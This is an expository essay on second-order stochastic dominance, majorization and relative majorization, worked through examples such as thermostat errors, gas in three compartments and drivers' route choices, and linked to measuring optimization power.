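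## Two regulators with the same average error: second-order dominance

Some outcomes, such as temperatures, can be ranked and also have measurable distances between them. *Second-order stochastic dominance* (second-order dominance) uses these distances and an assumption about attitudes to spread to rank some pairs of distributions that first-order dominance leaves unranked.

Take three thermostats and measure each one's error, the difference in degrees between the room and the dial at a random moment.

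| Thermostat | Errors and their probabilities | Mean | Variance | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 or +1, 0.5 each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 or +2, 0.5 each | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 with 0.84; −2.5 or +2.5, 0.08 each | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

If outcomes are ordered from cold to warm, first-order dominance can't rank any two of these distributions, because a distribution that strictly dominates another has a higher mean, and these all have mean zero.

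### The average shortfall

Pick a temperature t. The shortfall below t is the number of degrees by which the room is colder than t, or zero if it isn't colder. If F(x) is the probability of an outcome no higher than x, the average shortfall is the area under F up to t:

I(t) = ∫ F(x) dx from −∞ to t = average of max(t − outcome, 0).

One distribution second-order dominates another if its average shortfall below t is no larger than the other's for any t. With finitely many outcomes, the curves of average shortfall against t are straight between outcomes, so we only need to compare them at the outcomes that occur in either distribution, as Abe (2024) notes in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*.

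| Average shortfall below | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| +1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| +2 | 2 | 2 | 2.04 |
| +2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A's shortfall is never larger than B's, so A dominates B. A and C are incomparable because A has the smaller shortfall at −1 and +1 but the larger one at 0. B and C are also incomparable, even though B's variance is four times C's. C is usually far more accurate, but with B the room is never more than 2 degrees too cold.

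*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) starts from an equivalent definition based on utility functions. One distribution dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every increasing *concave* utility function, meaning one in which each further degree adds no more utility than the one before. Someone with such a function never prefers a gamble to getting its average for certain.

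The proof resembles the one for first-order dominance, with bent lines in place of steps. Each bent line is the negative of the shortfall below some threshold t. It rises by one per degree up to t and is flat after that, so it is increasing and concave. If every increasing concave function has at least as high an average under A as under B, then so does every bent line, and A's average shortfall is never larger than B's. Conversely, on a finite set of outcomes, any increasing concave function is a constant plus a sum of bent lines with nonnegative weights. If every bent line has at least as high an average under A as under B, then so does the sum.

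The bent lines also show which owners would disagree about A and C. An owner who minds every degree of cold equally loses 0.5 on average with A and 0.2 with C, and so prefers C. An owner whose orchids tolerate one degree of cold but suffer beyond that loses nothing with A and 0.12 on average with C, and so prefers A. A and C have the same mean and variance, so neither owner can use those to choose between them.

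### B as a spread of A

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, considered four definitions of when a random quantity X is more variable than another, Y, with the same mean: X equals Y plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers Y to X, X has more weight in the tails, or X has a higher variance. They argued that the first three lead to the same partial order and that variance leads to a different one.

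The tails version uses *mean-preserving spreads*, which move probability outwards from the center while keeping the mean fixed. Moving the probability at −1 down to −2 and the probability at +1 up to +2 turns A into B. Equal probabilities move equally far in opposite directions, so the mean stays at zero and B is a mean-preserving spread of A.

Adding noise to A's error produces B, which is why risk-averse people agree that A is at least as good. When A's error is +1, the noise changes it to +2 with probability 3/4 and to −2 with probability 1/4, which still averages +1. When A's error is −1, the noise changes it to −2 with probability 3/4 and to +2 with probability 1/4. The chance of +2 is then 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.5, so the result is B. Somebody with a concave utility function likes each of these gambles no better than the outcome it replaces, and so likes B no better than A. The noise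 averages zero at each of A's errors, but its distribution depends on the error. It is +1 or −3 when A is too warm, and −1 or +3 when A is too cold.

No such replacement turns A into C or C into A. Replacing A's +1 with a mixture of C's outcomes that still averages +1 would move at least 0.4 of that outcome's probability to +2.5. Likewise, replacing −1 would move at least 0.4 of its probability to −2.5. The two large errors would then have a total probability of at least 0.4, but in C they have only 0.16. A can't be a spread of C either, because spreading never removes the extreme outcomes.

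The 1970 proof has a gap, which Abe describes. Rothschild and Stiglitz's spreads change the probabilities of four outcomes at a time. In 2011, Deb and Seo gave an example of two distributions that the order ranks but that no finite series of such spreads connects. The theorem holds if a spread may instead take probability from one outcome and split it between a lower and a higher one, as in the replacements at +1 and −1. Abe gives a direct construction that uses only outcomes already present in one of the two distributions.

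Only some families of utility functions have a matching construction. Yang and Yang (2026) prove in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that one can reach every lower-ranked distribution by replacing outcomes one at a time with something no better exactly when the family contains the pointwise minimum of any two of its members. Concave functions meet this condition, but increasing straight lines, which rank distributions by their mean alone, do not. For example, a coin flip between −10 and +10 has the same mean as a certain 0, but no series of such replacements turns the coin flip into the certain 0, because replacing −10 with 0 is an improvement.

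Majorization of the outcome probabilities ignores distance, so it treats A and B as equal because each has two outcomes with probability one half. *Extreme Points and Majorization* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack, 2026) defines majorization more broadly, for increasing functions. When applied to the cumulative distribution functions of A and B, this definition is second-order dominance with equal means.

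### Distances, attitudes and the missing set point

Unlike first-order dominance, second-order dominance can change when we relabel the outcomes, even if we keep their order. Suppose the thermostats control an incubator holding a culture whose growth rate doubles with every degree. Relative to the rate at the dial setting, A gives a growth rate of 2 or 1/2, averaging 1.25, while B gives 4 or 1/4, averaging 2.125. If we compare the thermostats by growth rate instead of temperature, A no longer dominates B, because somebody who cares only about average growth prefers B. B doesn't dominate A either, because its worst outcome is worse.

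Using this order therefore requires meaningful distances and the assumption that everybody concerned dislikes spread, or at least doesn't seek it. Nobody has to specify how strong the dislike is, because A ranks above B for an owner who is nearly indifferent to spread as well as for one who is extremely averse to it.

The order is also sensitive to small differences in the mean. If A ran 0.01 degrees colder, it would no longer dominate B, because an owner who wants only a higher average temperature would prefer B. A definition based on increasing functions also excludes an owner who dislikes both heat and cold. Rothschild and Stiglitz include this owner by comparing only distributions with equal means and allowing every concave function, including those that peak and then fall. Allowing these extra functions doesn't change the ranking when the means are equal, because adding a steep enough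 rising line to a concave function makes it increasing over any bounded range and adds the same amount to both expected utilities.

The ranking therefore doesn't identify a set point, the temperature a thermostat is built to reach. If each owner's loss is the squared difference between the room's temperature and the one they want, an owner who wants the dial setting loses 1 on average with A and 4 with B. An owner who wants the room five degrees warmer loses 26 with A and 29 with B. Both prefer A, so A's higher rank is no evidence about which temperature either device was built to reach. The mean is a reasonable guess, though a regulator designed to avoid cold more than heat might average slightly above its set point.

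If the set point is known, we can rank outcomes by how close they are to it and use first-order dominance again. A is always closer than B, so it dominates B without any assumption about the size of a degree. C remains incomparable with both because it is usually exact but sometimes further off than either. For these three thermostats, knowing the set point gives the same ranking as knowing the distances and assuming a dislike of spread.

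### When a stronger system has more spread

Low spread is evidence of steering only in comparison with a baseline. A cellar with no thermostat may stay at exactly the same temperature all year. If that temperature is the mean of A, B and C, the cellar second-order dominates all three, although nothing regulates it. If a room without a thermostat would be equally likely to be 5 degrees too warm or 5 degrees too cold, then A, B and C all dominate that baseline, and we can credit each with reducing the spread.

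Even with a baseline, less spread doesn't always mean stronger steering. Suppose a laboratory needs a new material with a score of 100. One search program always finds a material that scores 10. Another scores 0 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise. Both average 10, so the second program's results are a mean-preserving spread of the first's. The first program therefore second-order dominates the second, even though only the second ever reaches the goal.

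Suppose random sampling scores 0 half the time and at least 10 the other half, reaching 100 once in a billion tries. The steady program then averages 1 bit of optimization power, and the risky one about 3 bits. Ranking programs by average bits can contradict second-order dominance because bits needn't be a concave function of the score. Here, going from 0 to 10 adds 1 bit, or 0.1 per point, while going from 10 to 100 adds about 29 bits, or 0.32 per point.

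The problem arises for any goal that isn't concave. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that if a smooth utility function is neither concave nor convex over the range of outcomes, some spreads raise expected utility and others lower it. If the function is convex, no spread lowers expected utility, and the ranking is reversed. Second-order dominance therefore suits systems that keep a quantity near some level, but it can misrank systems that search for rare successes. Someone who doesn't know a system's goal can't tell from the outcome distribution alone which kind it is.

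### Adding independent noise

Suppose the owner cares about the temperature at a desk by the window, which is the thermostat's error plus the effect of a draft. If the draft is independent of the thermostat, A still dominates B at the desk, because A does at least as well for each possible strength of the draft. Adding such a draft can also make one thermostat dominate another when neither did before.

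The uncertain background that Tarsney adds to payoffs can do this for first-order dominance. Suppose an option saves two lives or causes one death, with equal chance. Doing nothing has a better worst case, so neither option dominates without the background. With the background included, the gamble helps reach a given target total if it saves two lives and the background is less than two lives short of the target. It hurts if it causes a death and the background exceeds the target by less than one life. The helpful range is twice as wide as the harmful one. If the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within any stretch of three lives, the helpful range is also more probable at every target, so the gamble dominates.

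The background uncertainty doesn't have to be enormous. Tarsney supposes that the background follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of its middle value, and that the chooser is 95% sure the background lies within 500 lives of that value. If the chance of causing a death is 0.5, the chance of saving two lives has to exceed 0.25 for the gamble to have a positive expected value, and only about 0.2523 for it to dominate doing nothing. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, the two thresholds are proportionally much further apart, at 0.00025 and about 0.0030.

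Pomatto and colleagues prove in general that if one gamble has a strictly higher mean than another, some independent noise makes the first dominate the second in the first-order sense. For a coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10, compared with no bet, noise with a standard deviation of about $3,500 is enough. They also prove a version that applies to the thermostats. If two distributions have equal means, some independent noise makes the one with strictly lower variance second-order dominate the other.

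C has a lower variance than B, so adding suitable independent noise to both puts C above B. A short calculation shows that a slight draft is enough, one with a Laplace distribution and a scale of 0.3 degrees, so that its density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 0.3 degrees away from zero. But no independent noise can rank A and C, because they have the same variance. The area between two integrated curves, counting stretches where the order reverses as negative, is half the difference in variance, which is zero for A and C. Noise spreads out the gap between the curves but leaves its total area unchanged, so the curves still cross.

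A small change in the error probabilities breaks such a tie. If C's large errors had probability 0.079 each instead of 0.08, its variance would be slightly below A's, and adding Laplace noise with a scale of 6 degrees would put C above A. If they had probability 0.081 each, wide enough noise would put A above C. The more noise of a suitable kind we add, the closer the partial order comes to ranking equal-mean systems by variance alone.

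The noise also has to have thick enough tails. Normally distributed noise, however wide, never puts C above B. For example, an extremely cautious owner whose utility at error x is −e^(−4x) has an expected utility of about −1,490 with B and −1,763 with C. C's is lower because it sometimes lets the room get colder. Independent normal noise multiplies both numbers by the same finite factor, so the owner still prefers B. With the Laplace noise, the factor is infinite, and neither expected utility is defined. The definition of dominance counts only functions whose expectations exist, so this owner's preference no longer prevents C from dominating B.

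The missing expected utility is only part of the explanation. If the owner's utility curve continues as a straight line below some very low temperature, the expected utility exists again, and the owner prefers C. The thick-tailed part of the noise can also be small; in the $12 example, it is present only about 1% of the time, and the noise is otherwise normal. But a real draft has a maximum strength, and bounded noise can never make C dominate B, because C's worst case is still half a degree colder than B's. For real rooms, then, the theorem supports only the weaker claim that all but the most cautious owners would prefer C.

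Thick tails are more plausible for Tarsney's background. There is no known upper limit on the size of the universe or on how many beings in it can fare well or badly. Tarsney estimates that someone who counts the welfare of all these beings should have a background whose middle half spans at least a billion lives. Someone who cares only about their own family has a much narrower background, although Tarsney argues that the results partly carry over to such people. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and payoff of two options but disagree about whether one dominates, because they count different things as part of the outcome.

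The same is true of measuring steering. B and C are incomparable if the outcome is the thermostat's error alone. If the outcome also includes an independent, thick-tailed disturbance, C can rank higher, even though neither device's behavior has changed.

If the other variable isn't independent, even a ranked pair can switch places. Suppose the numbers for A and B are the amounts by which each device warms or cools a room, rather than final errors, and the weather also shifts the temperature by 2 degrees up or down, with equal chance. B always offsets the weather's effect, so the room stays at the dial setting. A warms or cools the room independently of the weather, so the room is off by 1 or 3 degrees. A dominates B when we compare the devices' contributions, but B dominates A when we compare the resulting room temperatures. B's contribution varies so much because it cancels the weather's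 effect.

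## Gas in three compartments: majorization

First-order dominance requires a ranking of outcomes, and second-order dominance also requires distances between them. *Majorization* requires neither, because it compares two distributions only by how concentrated their probabilities are. We can therefore apply it without knowing what goal a system has, if any.

*Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022) explains majorization with an example from a 1977 paper by Alden Mead. Two walls divide a box of gas into three compartments. In the split state, the compartments hold shares (1/2, 1/2, 0) of the molecules. In the peaked state, they hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). If the gas starts in the split state and somebody removes the walls, it won't reach the peaked state by itself, because the first compartment would have to become fuller than it already is, and diffusion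 evens out the numbers in neighbouring compartments.

Shannon entropy doesn't rule out the change from split to peaked, because the change raises it. Entropy is minus the sum of p log₂ p over the compartments, and it is highest when the gas is evenly spread. The split state has an entropy of 1 bit and the peaked state about 1.25 bits. Gas entering the empty compartment raises the entropy by more than the crowding in the first compartment lowers it.

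### Partial sums and guessing games

One distribution majorizes another if, for every k, its k largest probabilities add up to at least as much as the other's k largest.

| Sum of | Split | Peaked |
|---|---|---|
| The largest share | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The two largest | 1 | 5/6 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The peaked state has the higher sum in the first row and the lower sum in the second, so the two states are incomparable. Under majorization, a gas can move only to distributions that its current one majorizes, so neither state can change into the other. For two distributions over three outcomes drawn uniformly at random, a short integration gives a 3/4 chance that majorization ranks them. The chance for first-order dominance is 2/3.

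Hack and colleagues also describe majorization in terms of a casino owner choosing a new game. Gamblers bet on a set of outcomes and win if the result is in the set. A gambler who may bet on two outcomes picks the two most likely, so the chance of winning is the sum of the two largest probabilities. The owner prefers one game to another if gamblers have no better chance of winning it, however many outcomes they bet on. In one such game, gamblers guess which compartment a random molecule is in. The owner loses less often with the split gas if they get one guess, but with the peaked gas if they get two. An owner who doesn't know how many guesses gamblers will want can't choose between the two gases. But any two coins can be ranked, and the owner prefers the fairer one.

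Brandsen, Geng and Gour (2021), in *What is Entropy?*, use the same two distributions as a pair of dice and let the number of guesses be random. Suppose a player gets one guess with probability t and two guesses otherwise. The peaked die then wins with probability 5/6 − t/6 and the split die with probability 1 − t/2, so the peaked die is the better choice when t is more than one half. One die majorizes another exactly when it is at least as good a choice for every such distribution of guesses. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* extends these games to players who see a related clue before they guess, and averages their chance of winning over the clues.<br>

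### Transfers, mixing and convex functions

Economists compared incomes in this way before physicists compared gases. When a richer person gives a poorer one no more than half the gap between them, incomes become more equal. The same operation on probabilities is called a *transfer*. For example, moving 1/6 from the first compartment to the second turns the peaked state into (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), which the peaked state majorizes. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) lists several equivalent forms of majorization. The first is that one distribution majorizes another exactly when a finite series of transfers and relabellings turns the first distribution into the second.

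Transfers never raise a partial sum. Conversely, transfers can turn a distribution into any target it majorizes. To show this, we list both distributions from the largest probability to the smallest. We choose an entry where the majorizing distribution is higher than the target and the nearest later entry where it is lower, with only matching entries in between, and transfer the smaller of the two differences from the first to the second. Each transfer makes at least one more entry match and keeps every partial sum at least as large as the target's, so n outcomes require at most n − 1 transfers.

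Equivalently, one distribution majorizes another exactly when some *doubly stochastic matrix* turns the first into the second. Such a matrix is a table of nonnegative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. For the gas, the entry in row i and column j is the fraction of compartment i's molecules that move to compartment j. The rows add up to 1 because no molecules disappear. The columns add up to 1 if an evenly filled box stays evenly filled. In the example above, the first two compartments each send a third of their gas to the other. The first loses 2/9 of all the gas and gains 1/18, which leaves it with 1/2.

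Applying any doubly stochastic matrix is equivalent to choosing a relabelling at random. The exchange above has the same effect as leaving the labels alone with probability 2/3 and swapping the first two with probability 1/3. So if someone sometimes mixes up the labels on a system's outcomes, independently of the outcome, the recorded distribution can only move down the order.

The last form uses convex functions, whose slope never falls. One distribution majorizes another exactly when the sum of f(p) over its outcomes is at least as high for *every* continuous convex function f. The transfer form implies this one because a transfer brings two probabilities closer together, which never raises the sum of a convex function. The converse needs only bent lines, as with second-order dominance. The bent line for a threshold c is zero up to c and p − c above it, so its sum over outcomes is the total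 amount by which probabilities exceed c. The sum of the k largest probabilities is the minimum over c of kc plus this total excess. So if one distribution has at least as much excess over every threshold, its partial sums are also at least as high.

Majorization is closely related to mean-preserving spreads. The three probabilities in the gas example always average 1/3. If we treat them as three equally likely amounts of money, the more concentrated list is a mean-preserving spread of the other. A thermostat with a strong effect makes the probabilities of the temperatures more unequal, even though it makes the temperatures themselves less spread out.

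### Single numbers that agree with the order

A function of a distribution is *Schur-convex* if, whenever one distribution majorizes another, it gives the first at least as high a value as the second. The partial sums are Schur-convex, and so is any sum that applies the same convex function to each probability. Negative Shannon entropy is one such sum, so it never reverses a majorization ranking, but it also ranks the pairs that majorization doesn't.

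The Rényi entropies show how much the choice of function matters. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(p) = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ p_i^α,

with Shannon entropy as the limit at α = 1. Higher orders give more weight to the largest probabilities. Loomis and Crutchfield (2018), in *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes*, plot these entropies for an incomparable pair, and the curves cross. The curves for the gas cross at exactly order 2.

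| Order | What it depends on | Split, bits | Peaked, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of compartments with any gas | 1 | 1.58 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Chance that two random molecules share a compartment | 1 | 1 |
| Infinite | Largest share | 1 | 0.58 |

The split state counts as more concentrated at entropy orders below 2, and the peaked state does at orders above 2. If a report gives only one entropy for such a pair, the choice of order determines which state ranks as more concentrated.

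The choice of entropy makes no difference when one distribution majorizes all the others. Loomis and Crutchfield use this to compare models that predict a random sequence of symbols. The entropy of the distribution over a model's internal states measures how much memory the model needs. Among the classical models they consider, the ε-machine's state distribution majorizes all the others, so the ε-machine needs the least memory by every Rényi entropy. Some processes have no such best quantum model, and which quantum model needs the least memory depends on the entropy used.

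Gottwald and Braun apply the same mathematics to decisions. In their account, someone choosing among N options starts with equal probabilities and gradually concentrates the probability on fewer options. They call the reverse of a transfer an elementary computation, and they accept any function that rises strictly with majorization as a cost function for deciding.

They also give a reason to prefer Shannon entropy. Up to a constant factor, it is the only such cost that always adds up across the stages of a decision. Picking one of four options costs 2 bits, whether the decider does it in one step or halves the options twice. Another possible cost is N times the sum of the squared probabilities, minus 1, where N is the number of options at the start of each step. With this cost, picking one of four costs 3 in a single step but only 2 in two halvings. This is a good argument for Shannon entropy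 if costs should add up, but a gambler with one guess would still count the peaked gas as more concentrated than the split gas, because the guess is more likely to be right.

### Why no finite set of entropies is enough

One entropy can't reproduce majorization. Ruch and Mead (1976) stated in *The principle of increasing mixing character and some of its consequences* that even a finite set of functions that must all increase in an irreversible process would not be enough. Hack and colleagues prove a precise version, with two requirements. Each function must change strictly whenever one distribution majorizes another but not the reverse, as Shannon entropy does. For every incomparable pair, at least two of the functions must rank the distributions in opposite orders. Shannon entropy alone meets both requirements when there are two outcomes, but any family that meets them for three or more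 outcomes is infinite.

For n outcomes, the n − 1 partial sums in the definition of majorization decide whether one distribution majorizes another. A companion paper, *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022), proves that no smaller family of functions can. This doesn't contradict the point above, because a partial sum doesn't always strictly decrease when the gas becomes less concentrated. When the peaked gas becomes (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), the sum of the two largest shares stays at 5/6. A transfer between the second and third compartments can likewise leave the largest share unchanged.

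Hack and colleagues require strict change because they want each function to work as a second law of thermodynamics. Physicists often find equilibrium by maximizing entropy under some constraint. A function that stays constant during some irreversible changes can reach its best value while the gas is still out of equilibrium.

Their proof uses two families of distributions. With convenient numbers, for any x between 0.5 and 0.6, let

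- U(x) = (x, 0.95 − x, 0.05), with partial sums x and 0.95;
- L(x) = (x, 0.85 − x, 0.15), with partial sums x and 0.85.

U(x) majorizes L(x), and increasing x moves either distribution up the order. But if y is larger than x, L(y) and U(x) are incomparable, because L(y) has the larger first sum and the smaller second sum.

Now suppose that finitely many strict functions, each higher for more concentrated distributions, reproduce majorization. For each x and each y above x, at least one function must give L(y) a higher value than U(x). Since there are finitely many functions, one of them must do this for values of y arbitrarily close to x. Its value for L(y) rises with y, so it gives L(y) a higher value than U(x) for every y above x. Each x has such a function, and there are uncountably many values of x, so some single function, f, must work for uncountably many of them.

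For each of those x, f(U(x)) is strictly higher than f(L(x)), which leaves a gap between them on the number line. The gaps for different x don't overlap, because f(L(y)) is higher than f(U(x)) whenever y is larger than x, so each gap contains a different fraction. But there are only countably many fractions, so there can't be uncountably many gaps. This argument doesn't apply to the partial sums, because the largest probability is the same for U(x) and L(x), which leaves no gap.

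An infinite family that works is easy to build. Each function is negative entropy plus a positive rational multiple of one partial sum. The entropy term makes each function strict, and a large enough multiple makes the partial sum determine how the function ranks any incomparable pair.

Agreement among many entropies is therefore weaker evidence of majorization than it looks. For example, every Rényi entropy of positive order up to 11 is lower for (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) than for (0.551, 0.299, 0.15), which indicates that the first is more concentrated. Majorization leaves the pair unranked, because a gambler with one guess does slightly better with the second. Comparing the partial sums, which takes two comparisons here, is a better test for majorization than calculating more entropies.

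Recording something irrelevant can also create a ranking, as independent noise did for second-order dominance. The distributions (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) are incomparable. But if we toss a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and count its result as part of each outcome in both distributions, the first majorizes the second. Physicists call this relation trumping. Hack and colleagues show that, with three or more outcomes, no finite family of functions can characterize its strict form by all increasing together. No such coin or die can rank the two states of the gas, because the peaked state has both the larger maximum and the larger minimum, and this stays true after we add an independent result. Brandsen and colleagues show that if one die must be at least as good as another with *every* possible extra die, the order is majorization again.

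### When likelier outcomes are the better ones

Majorization adds up probabilities from the most likely outcome down, and first-order dominance adds them up from the best outcome down. These sums are the same if better outcomes are always at least as likely as worse ones. Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* for an agent that spreads its choices over several actions because its estimates of their costs may be wrong. The agent never gives a higher-cost action a higher probability than a lower-cost one, so the two orders coincide for two such agents facing the same costs. The orders also agree about the boat, whose autopilot's distribution both majorizes and first-order dominates the baseline.

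Each direction of the argument needs only one of the distributions to have this shape. If the *majorizing* system favours better outcomes, its chance of reaching the top k levels is the sum of its k largest probabilities. That is at least the sum of the other system's k largest probabilities, which is at least the other system's chance of reaching those levels, so majorization implies dominance. If the *dominated* system favours better outcomes, the same reasoning shows that dominance implies majorization. Without this condition the two orders can disagree, as with the two agents above, where majorization ranks Agent 2 first because it reaches the second-best state 99% of the time.

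Allahverdyan and colleagues use the shared order to say which agent takes less risk, but they compare only agents with the same expected cost. If the individual costs are all different, the order can't rank any two different distributions under that restriction, because a distribution that strictly dominates another has a lower expected cost.

Suppose three actions have losses of 0, 1 and 2. An agent that chooses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has an expected loss of 0.45, and so does one with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. The first agent takes the best action more often, and the second avoids the worst action more often. Allahverdyan and colleagues describe this conflict for three actions and settle it by minimizing Shannon entropy, which is 1.18 bits for the first agent and 1.19 for the second. They treat entropy as a way to extend a partial order to the pairs it leaves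 unranked. But when expected losses are equal, the partial order ranks no pairs, so the ranking depends entirely on the choice of entropy.

### A coin that always lands heads

Majorization is an imperfect description even of a gas, because it treats two distributions as tied when they differ only in the labels of their outcomes. It allows (1/2, 1/2, 0) to turn into (1/2, 0, 1/2), as if half the gas could jump from the second compartment to the third. Hack and colleagues therefore propose a stricter order for diffusion, in which only neighbouring compartments exchange gas and their shares can become more equal but never swap.

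This is harmless for a casino owner but a serious limitation for someone looking for steering. If drift reaches each of the eight jetties equally often, every other distribution majorizes the baseline, so majorization can detect that the autopilot is doing something even if we don't know where the owner lives. (When the baseline is uneven, we have to judge concentration relative to it.) But an autopilot that reads its map upside down and heads for the three farthest jetties ranks the same as one that heads for the three nearest.

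A player's chance of winning a dice game is a weighted sum of the probabilities, with the largest weight on the most likely outcome. If we read the weights as utilities, this sum is the system's expected utility under the goal that suits it best. One system therefore majorizes another exactly when, for every list of utilities, its expected utility is at least as high as the other's after we assign the utilities to outcomes as favourably as possible for each system. A high rank means that the system would be good at achieving some goal, but it isn't evidence that the system was aiming at that goal.

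A coin that always lands heads has the distribution (1, 0), which majorizes every other distribution over two outcomes. An optimizer that always reaches the outcome it prefers and a switch rusted in one position have the same rank as the coin, so majorization does not distinguish between them.

The test can also miss strong optimizers. Suppose a chess program wins every game but finishes in any of a thousand positions with equal probability. If the outcomes are final positions, a broken program that resigns before its first move majorizes the winning program, because the broken program's games always end in the same position. If the outcomes are win, draw and loss, the two programs tie, because one always wins and the other always loses. Merging outcomes never makes a distribution less concentrated, so an analyst can raise a system's rank by describing its results more coarsely.

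Comparing systems with different numbers of possible outcomes requires another convention. Loomis and Crutchfield add outcomes of probability zero to the shorter list, so a system that always produces the same one of two outcomes ties with a system that always produces the same one of three. They also describe a convention that rescales the lists to the same length, which ranks the system with three possible outcomes higher. This second convention is closer to optimization power, which also gives more credit for hitting a smaller fraction of the possible outcomes.

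Yudkowsky's reply to the coin problem is that "it always lands heads" is the shorter description. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that talk of goals is likely to be worthwhile when we can disturb the system so that we can't predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow range of final results. If somebody pushes the boat off course, we may not know which way it will turn, but we can still expect it to reach the village.

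That condition isn't enough by itself. A coin with heads on both sides meets it too, since the coin tumbles unpredictably and ends in a predictable state. Yudkowsky also requires that no better description make talk of optimization unnecessary. This excludes the coin, because "it has two heads" is such a description.

"It always ends up at the village jetty" does not do the same for the boat if some jetties are closed each day and the autopilot always goes to the open jetty nearest the village. That description fails whenever the village jetty is closed, while the preference ordering still predicts correctly. Specifying an ordering of eight jetties takes about 15 bits, whereas a table that lists a destination for each of the 255 possible sets of open jetties takes about 485. A sceptic could call the ordering a mechanical list of instructions, but that would not change its contents or its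 length. The coin has only one response to describe, so an ordering cannot shorten its description in this way.

The reply still depends on what counts as a short description. A comment under the post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* similarly argues that we can interpret any behaviour as strong optimization for exactly that behaviour, unless we require the goals we attribute to be simple in some background language. Different languages can make different goals simple. Yudkowsky also accepts that the answer depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human's behaviour from the workings of the brain, without mentioning what the human wants.

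## A search that starts from a prior: majorization relative to a baseline

Ordinary majorization ranks an even spread over outcomes lowest, which makes sense if every outcome is equally likely when nothing steers. But most baselines, meaning the distributions of outcomes without steering, are uneven. Suppose a harbour has eight jetties, and wind and current nearly always carry a drifting boat to the same three. Somebody is probably steering a boat that reaches all eight equally often, but ordinary majorization would still rank that boat lowest. *Relative majorization* ranks the baseline lowest instead.

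Gottwald and Braun use this order to extend their account of decision-making to people who don't start with equal probabilities. These people start from a prior, which gives the probability of picking each option without further thought and serves as the baseline distribution. Elementary computations now concentrate probability relative to this prior, and a cost function must increase along the new order.

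Suppose a driver can go home by a bridge, a ring road or a tunnel, and habitually takes them with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. After the driver hears a traffic report, the probabilities become 1/6, 3/4 and 1/12. (The numbers are from Gottwald and Braun, but the driving example is not.) A second driver with the same habits hears a different report and ends up with 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Ordinary majorization ranks the second driver's new probabilities equal to the old ones, because they are the same three numbers in a different order, even though this driver is now twice as likely to take the bridge and half as likely to take the tunnel.

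### Splitting the options into equal parts

Gottwald and Braun turn an uneven prior into an even one by splitting the options. Imagine a drum with one ticket for the bridge, three for the ring road and two for the tunnel. Each of the six tickets has probability 1/6, and drawing one at random reproduces the drivers' habits. To represent a driver's result, we divide each route's new probability equally among its tickets.

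| Probability of each ticket | Bridge (1 ticket) | Ring road (3 tickets) | Tunnel (2 tickets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First driver | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| Second driver | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The first driver's result becomes (1/6, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/24, 1/24). One result ranks at least as high as another relative to the prior if its ticket distribution majorizes the other's in the ordinary sense. To check this, we compare running sums of the ticket probabilities, largest first, which we write in twenty-fourths.

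| Sum of | Habits | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| The two largest | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| The three largest | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| The four largest | 16 | 22 | 20 |
| The five largest | 20 | 23 | 22 |
| All six | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Both drivers rank above their habits, but they are incomparable with each other. The second driver has the larger first sum, and the first driver has the larger third, fourth and fifth sums.

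We can also draw the sums as a curve, with prior probability on the horizontal axis and the driver's new probability on the vertical axis. We take the routes in order of the ratio of new to old probability, starting with the highest. The first driver's curve rises with slope 3/2 along the ring road to a height of 3/4, then with slope 1 along the bridge to 11/12, and then with slope 1/4 along the tunnel to 1. The second driver's curve has slope 2 along the bridge, slope 1 along the ring road, and slope 1/2 along the tunnel. The two curves cross at width 1/3 and height 1/2. The habits give a straight diagonal, and no other curve goes below it.

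The height of the curve at a given width is the best chance of hitting a target with that much prior probability, if we choose the target to suit the driver. (Statisticians use the same curve to describe tests between two hypotheses.) For targets of width 1/6, worth about 2.6 of Yudkowsky's bits, the second driver does better, hitting its best target with probability 1/3 against the first driver's 1/4. For targets of width 1/2, worth 1 bit, the first driver does better, with probability 3/4 against 2/3. An average in bits hides whether a system sometimes hits a small target or often hits a larger one.

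Each driver's probabilities are one elementary computation away from the habits. Relative to a prior, such a step moves probability from one option to another whose ratio of new to old probability is at least as high. The first driver moves 1/4 from the tunnel to the ring road, and the second moves 1/6 from the tunnel to the bridge. Relative to the habits, the second driver's whole move is a step up, but under ordinary majorization its first half would count as a step down, because it makes the tunnel and the bridge equally likely.

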